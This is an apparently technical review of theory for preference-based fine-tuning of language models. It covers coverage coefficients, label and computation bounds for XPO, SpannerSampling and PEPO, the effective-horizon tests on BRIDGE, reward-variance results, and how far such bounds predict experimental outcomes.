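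XPO needs fewer labels, but its policy is much harder to fit. With linear softmax policies, the DPO loss is convex, so every local minimum is global. The bonus term removes this property because log π(ỹ|x) contains −log Z(x), which is concave. Probability taken from ordinary responses can go to any of many rare ones, and each choice can produce its own local minimum. XPO's theorem assumes that the learner finds the global minimum. Xie and colleagues give no polynomial-time method for finding it, and their paper has no experiments.

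### Coverage sets a floor on computation

Labels can avoid the dependence on C_cov, but computation cannot, at least in the worst case. Foster and colleagues prove this in a model where the learner has access to the policy only through a sampling oracle, a black box that returns a response to a given prompt together with its features. A weak oracle draws only from π_ref, while a strong one draws from any policy π_θ that the learner names. Even with the strong oracle, an algorithm that does not label at least an eighth of all possible responses needs roughly

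T_comp ≳ min{C_cov, e^(R_max/β)}.

The hard case in the proof resembles the example above. One hidden response has a reward of 1, and its feature vector points in an unknown direction θ*. All other responses have a reward of 0 and a feature vector of zero. The learner can keep drawing from π_ref until the hidden response appears, or it can guess θ* and draw from the policy for that guess. Guessing hardly helps in high dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions, a random guess typically has an inner product of about 0.02 with θ*. At β = 0.05, that makes the hidden response only 1.6 times as likely as under π_ref. A failed guess also doesn't help the learner choose the next one.

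The full theorem is weaker than this summary. For R_max = 1, the bound is of order

min{e^(β²·d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C_cov}.

With β = 0.05 and 2,048 features, the first term is only 13. It reaches the second term, 22,000, at about 8,000 features. The example's figure of a million draws comes from direct counting, not from the theorem.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both counts polynomial if the base model has good coverage. Its first phase draws many pairs of responses from π_ref but gets labels for only a few. It computes the difference between each pair's feature vectors and discards the pair if earlier labelled pairs already cover that direction. Each labelled pair therefore adds information about a poorly covered direction, so the number of labels depends on d and the required accuracy, not on how many pairs the algorithm draws.

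In the hard case from the proof, nearly all of the first million responses have a feature vector of zero, and the algorithm discards them without labels. When the hidden response appears, its feature vector is nonzero, so the algorithm obtains a reward label for it. The algorithm therefore uses a million samples but only a couple of labels.

The second phase repeatedly estimates the reward from the labelled pairs and draws a new response, favouring those with higher estimated reward. It uses rejection sampling, which draws responses from π_ref, accepts each with a probability proportional to e^(estimated reward/β), and stops at the first acceptance. If the estimate were badly wrong for a response that the labelled pairs cover poorly, this could take far more than C_cov draws. The algorithm therefore ignores the estimate for such responses, which keeps the number of draws near C_cov.

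The next table compares the guarantees for the example at β = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with all constants and hidden logarithms set to 1.

| Method | Labels, d = 10 | Samples, d = 10 | Labels, d = 2,048 | Samples, d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from π_ref and label everything | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| XPO | 3 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| SpannerSampling | 3.6 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10²⁸ |

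XPO's sample counts leave out the computation needed for its difficult fit. SpannerSampling's sample counts are enormous because its bound on T_comp is C_cov·R_max²/β² times the square of T_data. This bound is loose, since the algorithm would do far better in the hard case, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial can be smaller. In this theorem, "computationally efficient" means only that the amount of computation grows polynomially.

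The trained policy also takes a lot of computation to use. SpannerSampling returns a reward estimate and a sampling procedure rather than updated model weights, so each answer to a user takes about C_cov draws from the base model, or about a million in the example.

### Why a better loss is not enough

Foster and colleagues prove that, for linear softmax policies and under a standard conjecture, changing the loss function cannot make XPO's fit easy. They call an algorithm proper if it draws every response it submits for labelling from some policy in the class. Online DPO and XPO are both proper, as is any method that trains a policy in the class on a modified loss and then samples from it. No proper algorithm can guarantee a polynomial number of labels and also run in polynomial time, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially in e^(1/β). The conjecture, a randomised version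 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features. Each response corresponds to a clause of a formula, and each θ assigns true or false to the formula's variables. A policy puts nearly all its probability on one uninformative response unless its θ satisfies a large share of the clauses. To get informative responses, a proper algorithm therefore has to solve the puzzle approximately, which is infeasible if the conjecture is true.

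The theorem doesn't apply to SpannerSampling, because SpannerSampling filters the base model's responses before asking for labels and its rejection sampling produces distributions outside the policy class. Nor does it apply to the many practical pipelines that draw several responses and choose which to label. The theorem also leaves open whether a different policy representation, such as the one χPO's penalty produces, would make exploration easier.

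### Where good coverage comes from

If computation depends on coverage, pre-training has to provide that coverage. Developers usually judge pre-training by cross-entropy, the average of −log π̂(y|x) over texts that the model π̂ has not seen. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that cross-entropy can mislead, and they propose the coverage profile, Cov_N. This is the share of texts from the training distribution to which π̂ gives at most 1/N of the probability that the distribution gives them. When Cov_N is low, best-of-N sampling, which draws about N responses and keeps the best, does nearly as well as the training distribution. Unlike C_cov, Cov_N can stay low when a few responses are badly covered.

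The two measures can differ widely. Suppose one text in a thousand contains a certain fact, and a model estimates that frequency from 500 texts. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 contains the fact, in which case the model that best fits the data gives it a probability of zero. The cross-entropy is then infinite, even though the model covers 99.9% of texts.

Cross-entropy over a whole response also adds up the errors of all its tokens. A model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value by a KL divergence, and Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most this divergence divided by log(N/e). If the divergence for a long response is 50 and N = 1,000, the bound is 8.5, which is uninformative because Cov_N is a share and can't exceed 1.

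The main theorem gives a better bound by using how maximum likelihood works. A model that makes a text 1,000 times too unlikely loses about 6.9 (the natural log of 1,000) in log-likelihood. If it does this on 5% of 10,000 training texts, it loses about 3,450 in total. It can be the best-fitting model only if it makes up the loss by fitting other texts better than the true distribution does. The size of the policy class limits how much a model can gain this way by chance. The argument is the same whether a missed text is a thousand or a trillion times too unlikely, so it still works for long responses.

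For token-level models that are linear in d fixed features, the resulting bound on Cov_N is about d/n times logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training texts. Response length affects only the logarithmic factors. With 2,048 features, a million texts of 1,000 tokens and N = 1,000, the bound is about 0.016 if constants are 1 and feature vectors have norm at most 1. This is one of the few guarantees in this area that remain informative at such sizes. It assumes that the model class contains the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues also prove that a single pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can reintroduce an error proportional to the response length, and that normalising the gradients removes it.

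In tests on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was the better predictor of whether a model would solve a problem in N attempts. The final divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but coverage did not. These measurements require the true probability of each text, which nobody knows for ordinary writing, so researchers cannot directly repeat the experiment on a model trained on web text.

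### On-policy training improves its own data

Online DPO can benefit from better coverage without an exploration bonus, as long as it can get started. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version that draws a large batch of responses from the current policy, labels them, refits the policy and repeats. Each update moves the policy closer to π*, so it covers π*'s responses better and the next batch is more informative.

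Let C be the worst coverage of π* by any policy within the initial search region, measured through the features. In the worst case, a learner with data only from π_ref needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons, where ε is the error in the policy's weights. On-policy DPO needs about

max{R²/ε², C·log(R/ε)},

where R bounds the size of the weights and β is about 1/R. With C = 10⁶, R = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 5 million comparisons, against 100 million for the offline learner. But the first batch alone still needs about a million. On-policy training pays for poor coverage at the start, and after that greater accuracy costs much less.

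Kim and colleagues also describe a way to remove C from the label count. Before training, they compute a distribution over prompts and responses whose features cover every direction well, and mix it with samples from the current policy. Two rounds are then enough. But this again replaces labels with computation, because computing the distribution involves finding the response with the most unusual features, which for real text means searching an astronomically large set.

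Kim and colleagues' experiments support the advantage of on-policy data but don't test the explanation for it. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes with off-policy data raised it to 41.3%. The on-policy run received new labels in every round, and the researchers did not report coverage.

In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for general policy classes. They prove that a policy's coverage of π* is at most 1 + κ · (its gap in J_β) / β, where κ is of order e^(2·R_max/β). A policy close enough to optimal therefore covers π* well, but with R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, κ is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the gap has to fall to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ before the bound reaches 2.

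Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, propose a rival explanation for the success of online methods. They argue that online sampling helps because it resembles how people perceive a model's likely outputs. They selected offline data to imitate that perception and matched the results of online training while running up to six times faster. This should not have worked so well if good coverage required fresh samples, although the selection may also have improved coverage.

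### Why greedy methods can look so efficient

Online DPO is greedy, meaning it samples from its current best estimate and adds no bonus for exploring. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that the usual theory underrates such methods because its standard is too strict. A small gap in J_β requires the right probability for every response, but in many uses the developer needs only the response that the learned reward ranks highest. Kang measures the reward lost by always choosing that response.

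By this measure, the expected loss from n offline comparisons shrinks like e^(−cn), so the number of comparisons needed to reach a loss of ε grows only with log(1/ε). For greedy online training, the total loss stays below a fixed constant, however many rounds are run. Wu and colleagues had earlier shown that the total gap in J_β grows like log T over T rounds. Kang assumes that the class contains the true reward, and that every reward in the class ranks one response above all others by a fixed margin. With this margin, a slightly wrong reward still ranks the right response first, and the chance of a seriously wrong reward falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

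Poor coverage still matters in this result because it determines the constant c. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 10⁻⁶ under π_ref, and the learner knows that one of them earns a reward of 1, but not which one, and that everything else earns 0. Only one comparison in 250,000 contains either answer, so the exponential decline takes millions of comparisons to become noticeable. Kang's formula for c gives about 3 × 10¹⁶ comparisons for ε = 0.01, even with only these two candidate rewards. The online constant contains a further factor of e^(8·R_max/β), which is about 10⁶⁹ at β = 0.05.

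Kang's simulation avoids this difficulty. It has six possible responses, each with probability one sixth under the reference policy, and Kang chose a problem with a clear gap between the best response and the second best. The loss was close to zero well before round 100. This agrees with the theorem, but it is weak evidence about a model that rarely writes the best response.

### Does the dependence on coverage carry over to real models?

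Part of the tabular analysis applies to real language models. If a model can find an answer only by sampling it, and nothing it sees beforehand points towards that answer, then an answer with a one-in-a-million probability takes about a million samples to find. This is as true of a transformer as of a linear softmax policy. A problem that is hard for a simple policy class also stays hard for any larger class, unless the learner has extra information.

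Real models often do have extra information, because they train on many prompts at once. If a model gets each step right 87% of the time, it solves a 100-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, it solves the same problem about once in 170 attempts. Foster and colleagues' lower bound excludes this kind of transfer because it uses a single prompt, and a table also excludes it.

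Even with one prompt, using partial answers can reduce computation. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probabilities that π* and π_ref assign to a single next step. In the 100-step problem it is at most 1.15, while C_cov is close to a million at β = 0.05. They prove that an algorithm that returns to partial answers and explores from there can run in time polynomial in the smaller coefficient. This requires π* to be a linear softmax policy at every step. In effect, the features of a partial answer have to indicate how much reward it can still lead to, and finding such features is most of the work of solving many problems.

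The positive results carry over less well than the lower bound. SpannerSampling needs linear features to identify informative responses, and Foster and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the algorithm to realistic model classes such as transformers.

Chen and colleagues cite studies of large models in which a model's best-of-N performance strongly indicated how well it would do after reinforcement learning. We would expect this if training mostly made existing good answers more likely, but a generally stronger model would probably do better on both measures anyway. A more direct test would train a model on problems it solves once in ten thousand attempts, with and without easier problems mixed in, and count the samples it draws before its success rate starts to rise.

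## Do the bounds predict what happens in experiments?

A bound can be far too large and still be useful, as long as tasks with larger bounds take longer to learn. To check this, researchers need tasks where they can both compute the bound exactly and run the algorithm. Some video games and puzzles are small enough for this, but real language models are not, because nobody can write down the full table of prompts and responses.

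### A direct test on games

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 such tasks. It includes 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of generated games, and 33 grid puzzles from MiniGrid. The tasks last 10 to 200 steps and offer 3 to 18 actions at each step. All are deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome.

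The researchers used a program to enumerate every state of every task, up to tens of millions of states, and so computed the exact best score and value of each bound. They then ran two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps per task. PPO is also common in RLHF, and DQN estimates the value of each action. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

The next table compares five bounds with the number of steps PPO needed. T is the number of steps in a task, A the number of actions and S the number of states.

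| Bound | Formula | Rank correlation | Median error factor | Accuracy in predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | T·A^T/2 | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Covering length | T·L | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Planning window | T²·A^W | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
| Exploration bonus (UCB) | S·A·T | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | T²·A^H | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the bound puts the tasks PPO solved in exactly the right order of difficulty. The error factor is the larger of the bound and the actual number of steps, divided by the smaller. The last column shows how accurately each bound predicts whether PPO would succeed at all. Always guessing "yes" would be right 61% of the time, so the worst-case bound is almost no better than that.

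The worst case assumes that only one list of actions earns a reward, which forces the learner to try nearly every list. The covering length, L, is the number of rounds after which random play has a 50% chance of having tried every action in every state. The planning window, W, is the number of steps ahead the learner has to look if it ignores all later rewards.

The UCB bound applies to algorithms that seek out actions they have rarely tried. It is usually within a factor of 20 of PPO's result, but it is almost as bad as the worst-case bound at separating easy tasks from hard ones. It counts every state, while PPO can solve many tasks without visiting most states. The factor |X|·|Y|² in PEPO's bound similarly counts every table entry, whether or not a good policy needs it.

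None of the five formulas was proved for PPO. The UCB bound is for an algorithm called R-MAX, and the effective-horizon bound is for a simple algorithm called GORP. For comparison, the number of steps DQN needs predicts how many PPO needs with a correlation of 0.77 and an error factor of 2.3. The effective horizon therefore ranks tasks about as well as DQN's step count does, but it predicts the number of steps much less precisely.

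### What the effective horizon measures

The idea came from a pattern in the data. An action's value under the random policy is the average reward an agent gets by taking that action and then playing at random until the end. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action with the highest such value is optimal. PPO solved 77% of these tasks and only 29% of the other 51.

GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) makes direct use of this pattern. At each step it tries every possible list of the next k actions and finishes each one with random play, m times. It then averages the rewards and commits to the first action of the best list. This takes T²·A^k·m steps in total, which equals T²·A^H if

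H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It is small when a short search followed by a moderate amount of random play reveals the best action.

In a task with 50 steps and three actions per step, suppose only one sequence of 50 actions earns a reward. Random play after a correct first action then succeeds with probability 3⁻⁴⁹, so H is about 50 and the bound is no better than the worst case. If every correct action earns a point instead, the correct first action has a clearly higher average return and H is small. H stays small even if the agent receives all its points at the end, because the average returns don't change. But the planning-window bound leaves out rewards outside the window, so delaying the points raises W to 50.

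In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. That gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even this bound is more than a hundred times too large.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether the effective horizon predicts the benefit of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policy. On 77 modified puzzles, the predicted and actual changes in training time had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Bounds that ignore rewards always predict no change, yet they were off by factors of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. The effective horizon therefore gave some indication of which changes would help most, but it predicted the size of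 the benefit poorly.

### Why BRIDGE says little about generalisation

In a deterministic task with a fixed start, the solution is a list of actions. GORP finds that list without a neural network and never has to apply what it learned in one state to another. Laidlaw and colleagues chose deterministic tasks partly to avoid the question of generalisation, and they acknowledge that the effective horizon doesn't capture it. The equivalent for a language model would be finding a good response to a single prompt. BRIDGE therefore can't show whether a bound predicts how well a model answers prompts outside its training data.

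A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), gave every step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, so a memorised list of actions no longer works. Its algorithm, SQIRL, replaces GORP's averages with a neural network that predicts the result of random play from any state. GORP solved only 26 of the 155 modified tasks, compared with 69 for SQIRL, 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. On tasks that both solved, the number of steps SQIRL needed had a correlation of 0.83 with PPO's, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN. SQIRL solved no task that both PPO and DQN failed.

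This is good evidence that PPO succeeds for reasons similar to SQIRL's, but the 0.83 compares the two algorithms with each other, not with a bound. The bound for SQIRL contains the factor T³·d·A^H, where d measures the complexity of the network and grows with its number of weights. With 50 steps and d equal to one million, T³·d alone is about 10¹¹, while the experiments ran for only five million steps. The theorem also assumes that the network predicts accurately in new states from the same distribution, which neural networks often do for reasons the theorem doesn't explain.

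### The closest tests on language models

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that the pattern behind the effective horizon also holds in language, for every problem where a checker marks the finished answer right or wrong. A token's value under the random policy is the chance that random text after it completes a correct answer. This chance is above zero exactly when a correct answer is still possible, so always picking the token with the highest value leads to a correct answer.

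This doesn't make such problems easy. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a single correct answer of 100 tokens, random text completes the answer about once in 10⁵⁰⁶ attempts. No feasible amount of sampling could detect that, so the effective horizon H is about as long as the answer.

The same proof works if the base model, rather than the random policy, writes the continuation, as long as the base model gives every token some probability. The amount of sampling needed then depends on how often the base model completes a correct answer, so for problems like these, the effective horizon depends on much the same thing as the coverage coefficients in the theory of language models. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly replaced random play with a pre-trained policy on 82 BRIDGE tasks. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how this changed PPO's training time.

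ROVER, the practical algorithm from He and colleagues, departs from their theorem. It samples responses from the model it is training, not from a random policy, and it computes values from the change in each token's log-probability since the last update. On seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, ROVER raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base to 48.4%, compared with 41.1% for the best competing method. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 36.5% and 35.3%. Because of ROVER's departures from the theorem, these results don't test it, though they do support the algorithm.

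In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) study which measurements before reinforcement learning predict a model's accuracy after it, a question closer to the one behind BRIDGE. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematical problems. In one group of runs with Llama 3 8B, accuracy before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. In some runs, repeating the supervised data eight times instead of twice raised accuracy before reinforcement learning but led to a worse final model.

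Two other measurements predicted the final result better: the loss on held-out examples and the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts. Using them raised the explained share of variation by as much as 50 percentage points. The second measurement is a practical substitute for coverage, so this result supports the theory's emphasis on coverage. But Kang and colleagues estimated the relationship from data rather than deriving it from a theorem.

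Whether a theorem predicts anything can also depend on how it measures coverage. Chen and colleagues use the KL divergence between the model and its training distribution to derive a rule that coming within ε of the best success rate takes about e^(KL/ε) attempts. For a long response with a divergence of 50 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10²¹⁷ attempts. But in their graph-reasoning task, sampling several answers and keeping the best worked despite a large divergence.

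Developers can't measure the coverage profile on ordinary text, so Chen and colleagues also devised a tournament that compares saved versions of a model without using the true probabilities. In the same task, the versions the tournament selected solved more problems over many attempts than the version with the lowest KL divergence.

### PEPO on language models

Some papers treat the general success of RLHF as support for a bound. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the error shrinks as 1/√n when the data covers the reward features well, and presents this as new theoretical evidence for that success. But RLHF's success is consistent with almost any bound that improves with more data. The paper also warns that its assumption of linear rewards could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors in safety-critical uses.

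A stronger test is to find cases where the theory predicts that one method will fail and another won't. Barla and colleagues tried this with PEPO and DPO. They expected DPO to over-optimise, meaning that its responses get worse even as its training loss improves, because its guarantee depends on all-policy coverage. They expected PEPO to avoid this because its guarantee depends only on single-policy coverage. The theorem compares exact solutions and doesn't describe what happens from one pass over the data to the next, so the test assumes that longer training brings the model closer to the exact solution.

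The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion, all trained on UltraFeedback. After each pass over the data, Llama 3 70B Instruct compared their answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply. PEPO's rose and then levelled off, provided the ensemble had at least three members for the trained Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Mistral. Adding more members lowered the win rates of Zephyr and Mistral.

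The researchers also compared PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised loss, each after its best pass. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against the starting model.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

PEPO's lead over χPO is about 2.5 standard errors for each model, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. But those standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and every result comes from a single random seed. The comparison uses each method's best pass, which removes most of the later decline that PEPO is supposed to prevent, so something else must also contribute to the lead.

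The comparison also disadvantages the other methods. UltraFeedback's responses don't come from the starting model, so χPO's guarantee doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues suggested applying the supervised loss to preferred responses, but Barla and colleagues applied it to rejected responses too, to estimate the whole data distribution. That partly trains the model to write responses the labellers disliked.

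### How closely the experiments follow the theorem

The language-model runs used ensembles of two to four members, but the theorem requires thousands for responses of ordinary length. Barla and colleagues also ran an experiment that matches the tabular setting, with one prompt and 20 possible answers. The theorem's formula gives 32 members for 95% confidence, but an ensemble of three learned fastest, and adding more members slowed learning. The theory correctly predicted that an ensemble can be too large, but the size it recommended was about ten times too large even in this tabular experiment.

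Another small experiment tested PEPO's main theoretical advantage, that it doesn't need to know π_data. There were three answers, and the best one made up 93% of the data. When the reference policy matched the data, both PEPO and χPO beat DPO. When the reference policy instead gave the best answer a probability of only 0.00025, χPO treated that answer as if it were rare in the data and chose a worse one, while PEPO still found the best answer once it had enough data. This result agrees with the theorem in the setting the theorem describes.

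Even generating text from the theorem's policy proved impractical for language models. Exact sampling draws a complete response from one member and accepts it less often the more the members disagree. As training continued, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and evaluating one model took about 80 hours on a single GPU. The main experiments therefore used an approximation that takes the lowest probability separately for each token.

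The two rules can differ considerably. Suppose one member gives the two tokens of a response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Both give the whole response a probability of 0.45, so the original rule scores it at 0.45. The token-level rule scores it at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the gap tends to widen as responses get longer.

Barla and colleagues prove that the token-level rule is more pessimistic and derive a guarantee for it, but the extra pessimism increases the guarantee's error term. Their proof treats the rule as the exact optimum over whole responses, which is true only if the members agree equally well about what follows each possible token.

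### Pessimism or ordinary ensembling?

PEPO's gains on new prompts may come from combining several models. Averaging the predictions of separately trained models often cancels some of their individual errors, even when nothing in the method is pessimistic. Barla and colleagues suggest that the tabular setting may be accurate enough for practical post-training, but that doesn't explain the gains on new prompts.

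One of Barla and colleagues' results fits this explanation. To speed up exact sampling, they replaced the members' lowest probability with the average minus η times the standard deviation. The theory requires η = √(L − 1), about 1.4 for three members, which guarantees a score no higher than the minimum. They found that η = 0.1 worked better. If three members give a response probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the minimum is 0.2 and the theory's η gives a score of about 0.18, while η = 0.1 gives 0.29, almost the same as the plain average of 0.3. With η = 0.1, the rule had a higher win rate than the token-level minimum, but it also scored whole responses instead of single tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism.

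Some of PEPO's stability could also come from slower training. With about 61,100 comparisons and batches of 64, DPO makes about 955 updates per pass through the data. Each member of a three-model PEPO ensemble trains on a third of the data and makes about 318, so it needs three passes to make as many updates as DPO makes in one.

Researchers could separate pessimism from ordinary ensembling with little extra compute by training the members once and generating two sets of answers, one with the minimum and one with the average. The two rules choose different tokens mainly when one member strongly disagrees. Suppose three members give token A probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and all give token B 0.4. The average favours A and the minimum favours B. If pessimism matters, answers generated with the minimum should win more comparisons, especially late in training. If the two rules do equally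 well, the theorem's explanation for PEPO's success is probably wrong. Training a single DPO model with 318 updates per pass would show how much of the stability comes from slower training. Barla and colleagues report neither test for language models.

### Reward variance

A theoretical prediction about the speed of RLHF's second stage was more successful. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an accurate reward model can still train a policy very slowly. The speed also depends on the reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards are for responses the policy is likely to write.

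Suppose a policy writes a good response half the time, a mediocre one almost half the time, and a terrible one very rarely. One reward model gives these responses rewards of 0.01, 0 and −1. It ranks them perfectly, but the two common responses get almost the same reward, so training initially changes the policy slowly. A second reward model gives them 1, 0 and 0.5. It wrongly ranks the terrible response above the mediocre one, but it separates the two common responses clearly, so training a tabular policy with it is initially 100 times faster.

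The first theorem applies to any language model that writes one token at a time, including a neural network. It proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the slope of the objective is small and can't grow quickly during training.

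The other two theorems assume tabular policies. One shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The other shows that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. Both proofs show that training is slow with one reward model and fast with the other. The slow part follows from low reward variance, which also slows training for neural networks. Only the fast part needs the tabular assumption, because proving it requires Razin and colleagues to follow the policy throughout training, which they can do only for tabular policies. Even for these policies, the fast training time in the first result is inversely proportional to the starting probability of a good response, so training can still be slow when that probability is low.

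All three theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps, so the researchers checked the predictions with ordinary training. They used Pythia-2.8B as the policy and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the policy itself. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but they compressed its rewards into a narrow range. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they measured the following values.

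| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate but low-variance reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on a learned reward model worked better than training directly on the true reward. This advantage shrank with longer training because the policy began to exploit the learned models' errors.

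After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on UltraFeedback correlated at −0.51 with the increase in the true reward. The average of variance and accuracy best predicted that increase, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is not a general rule.

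Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models. The best reward model depended on the policy being trained, as the tabular theorem predicts. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gains in the true reward.

The largest reward model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, but the policies had at most about 3 billion. Like the GPT-2 tests by Shi and colleagues, these experiments test which option does better, not the size of any bound. Testing the −1/3 exponent would require lowering the variance in steps while keeping the ranking fixed, then measuring how much longer training takes at each step.

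## How should a practitioner weigh a "provably efficient" claim?

A paper that calls an algorithm "provably efficient" usually proves an upper bound on the number of labels the algorithm needs. Six questions help a developer decide how much weight to give that bound. The answers to the first four are usually in the theorem and its assumptions, and the answers to the other two are in the experiments.

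1. Which policies and rewards does the theorem cover? A theorem about tables describes tasks small enough to list, where each prompt comes up many times. One about linear rewards fits a reward model whose last layer alone is trained. One about general classes applies to a whole network, if the network can represent the target.
2. Which quantities grow with the model or the response length? The developer should put in real sizes, including β and R_max, and compare the result with the cost of not training at all. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, keeping π_ref loses at most R_max²/(8β) in J_β. A bound below that figure can support a labelling budget. A bound above it supports at most a comparison between methods.
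3. What must the learner know? Some theorems need π_data, the right features, the coverage coefficient or even the true reward. If the developer lacks any of these, the guarantee belongs to an idealised version of the method.
4. Does the bound count labels or computation? A bound on one does not limit the other.
5. Did the researchers run the algorithm they analysed? PEPO's language-model runs, for example, used far fewer policies than its theorem requires. Good results then support the version that ran, and the theorem supports the other one.
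6. Did an experiment isolate the component that the theory recommends? Beating a rival method is a reason to use an algorithm. Only a test with and without the component supports the theory's explanation.

### Assumptions that a larger model does not repair

A guarantee can do well on all six questions and still fail to cover what a developer cares about. Most of the theorems assume that one fixed reward function explains every labeller's choices. Suppose three equally large groups of labellers rank three answers in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each labeller is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function fits this cycle, and a larger network doesn't help, because the formula that connects rewards to choices doesn't allow cycles.

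General preference models drop the reward. They let P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) be any probability, as long as the two responses' chances of winning add up to one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, describe the goal as a game between two policies. Each policy tries to write the response that labellers prefer, and each pays a KL penalty for leaving π_ref. The game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy:

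π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(P(y beats π | x)/β).

P(y beats π | x) is the average win rate of y against responses drawn from π. π appears on both sides of the formula, so solving it requires repeated substitution. In the example with three groups and a uniform reference policy, the solution gives each answer a probability of one third, and no answer beats that policy more than half the time.

This handles cycles, but it doesn't settle what to do when people disagree. Win rates measure how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they feel. If 60% of labellers slightly prefer A and 40% find it dangerous, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, and the equilibrium favours it.

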